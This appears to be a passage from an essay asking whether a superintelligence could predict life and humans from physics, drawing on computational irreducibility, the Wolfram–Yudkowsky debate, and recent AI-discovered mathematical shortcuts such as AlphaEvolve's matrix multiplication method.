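That figure doesn't follow from his assumptions. If a team with an intelligence of 1 can build an AI with an intelligence of 2, then that AI can build one with an intelligence of 2 × √2, or about 2.8, and the next will reach about 3.4. But the series levels off at 4, so Naam is right that growth wouldn't run away if computing power stayed the same and his assumption about the difficulty were correct.

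Gwern replies that proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers in the worst case. For example, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet mathematicians have found the shortest trip through 85,900 cities, out of more than 10^386,000 possible orders. By 2007, they had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. A program can also make random choices and accept a small chance of error, or run on faster hardware. People can change the problem too, as when they paint lines on a warehouse floor to guide a robot with poor vision.

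This is a good reply to Naam, and most of it applies to a reasoner who starts from physics. Density functional theory gives approximate answers, for instance, and natural proteins are an unusually easy case of folding. But the reasoner cannot change the problem to an easier one, because the past four billion years have already happened. Approximation works well for route planning, where a route that is 0.05 percent too long is nearly as good as the best one, but it is less useful when small differences grow. A simulation of evolution that starts with an error of 0.05 percent may produce entirely different animals.

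### Wolfram and Yudkowsky on irreducibility

Wolfram thinks irreducibility limits every mind, including a superintelligence. In Wolfram Science's *Philosophical implications*, a note to his 2002 book, he calls irreducibility a new kind of limit to knowledge.

In November 2024 Wolfram and Yudkowsky talked for more than four hours on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk. According to MLST's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI threatens humanity's existence. Wolfram accepted that there might be risks but questioned whether AI would necessarily pursue goals in the way Yudkowsky fears.

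One listener, in the discussion below *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, complained that Wolfram kept returning to irreducibility, although Yudkowsky's argument might not depend on it. The complaint seems right, because an AI that competes with people only has to predict the world better than they do, and irreducibility limits people too. Wolfram would probably not dispute this. In *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk [Machine Learning Street Talk]* (2024), he said that he had long been used to dealing with computers smarter than he is, and regards the universe as smarter too.

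Irreducibility matters much more for a derivation of human beings, because the AI has to not only do better than people but also find out what evolution produces with far less work than evolution took.

Wolfram's view still allows shortcuts. He writes that an irreducible system always has infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that someone can predict with limited effort, and he expects AI to help find them. Computers have already found things that he says he could not have found himself. In 2000 he had a computer search possible axioms for logic, and it found a single axiom with six operations from which the rest of logic follows. The simplest set of axioms known before then had nine operations.

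In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram asks what minds with far more than our roughly 10^14 neural connections could do. He writes that the Principle of Computational Equivalence would leave little to discuss if the question were only about computation in general. But two minds that can perform the same computations may still notice different pockets of reducibility. One listener reports that Wolfram, in his conversation with Yudkowsky, suggested that a mind a million times faster than ours might not share our concept of space, and that an AI's physics could be alien to us but still valid. Such a mind might find shortcuts that no human would think of.

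Wolfram himself has written that the principle "might not be true" and that Rule 30 might perform a simpler computation than a hurricane or a brain.

### The shortcuts that AI has found so far

AI systems have recently found shortcuts that people had missed. The ordinary way to multiply two 4 by 4 grids of numbers takes 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The saving grows with the size of the grid, because we can divide larger grids into blocks, and the blocks into smaller blocks. For grids about a million numbers wide, the new method needs about 19 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

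An example from physics followed in February 2026. Alfredo Guevara and colleagues had worked out by hand very complicated formulas for how certain gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, interact in groups of up to six. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the formulas, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons, which another OpenAI model then proved. A few months later, a GPT model settled an 80-year-old geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős. Liron Shapira discusses this result in *Top Mathematicians Face Irrelevance* (2026).

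These results are a good reason not to assume that no shortcut exists just because nobody has found one. But in all three cases, people had stated the problem completely before the AI started work, and there was a way to check the answer. AlphaEvolve, for example, writes many programs and keeps the ones that score well, so it can work only on problems where a computer can calculate a score.

An answer to the question "What kinds of creature does physics tend to produce?" is much harder to check. The laws and a range of starting conditions may determine the answer, but we know of only one planet with life, and simulating evolution atom by atom takes far too much computation. A superintelligence could test parts of a theory on small simulations, such as a pool of molecules that copy themselves. But it could not simulate brains and societies from the atoms up, so it would have to trust what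 the theory predicts about them.

### Shortcuts for kinds and for instances

A shortcut to predicting kinds of life might be a theory that gives the odds that eyes, nervous systems or language will evolve on a planet with a certain chemistry, without tracking individual organisms. Nobody has shown that such a theory exists or ruled it out.

No theory of this sort could produce a particular instance, such as the human genome. Suppose a superintelligence had a theory of life that could predict 99 percent of the roughly 620 million bits of our genome that may matter. The superintelligence would still have to guess the other 6.2 million, and its chance of getting them all right would be 1 in 2^6,200,000.

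To do better, a superintelligence would need observations correlated with the missing bits. One uncompressed webcam picture contains more than 6.2 million bits, but a picture of an apple reveals almost nothing about the human genome. A chimpanzee's genome would be far more useful, because it matches ours at almost 99 percent of the letters that biologists can line up between the two.
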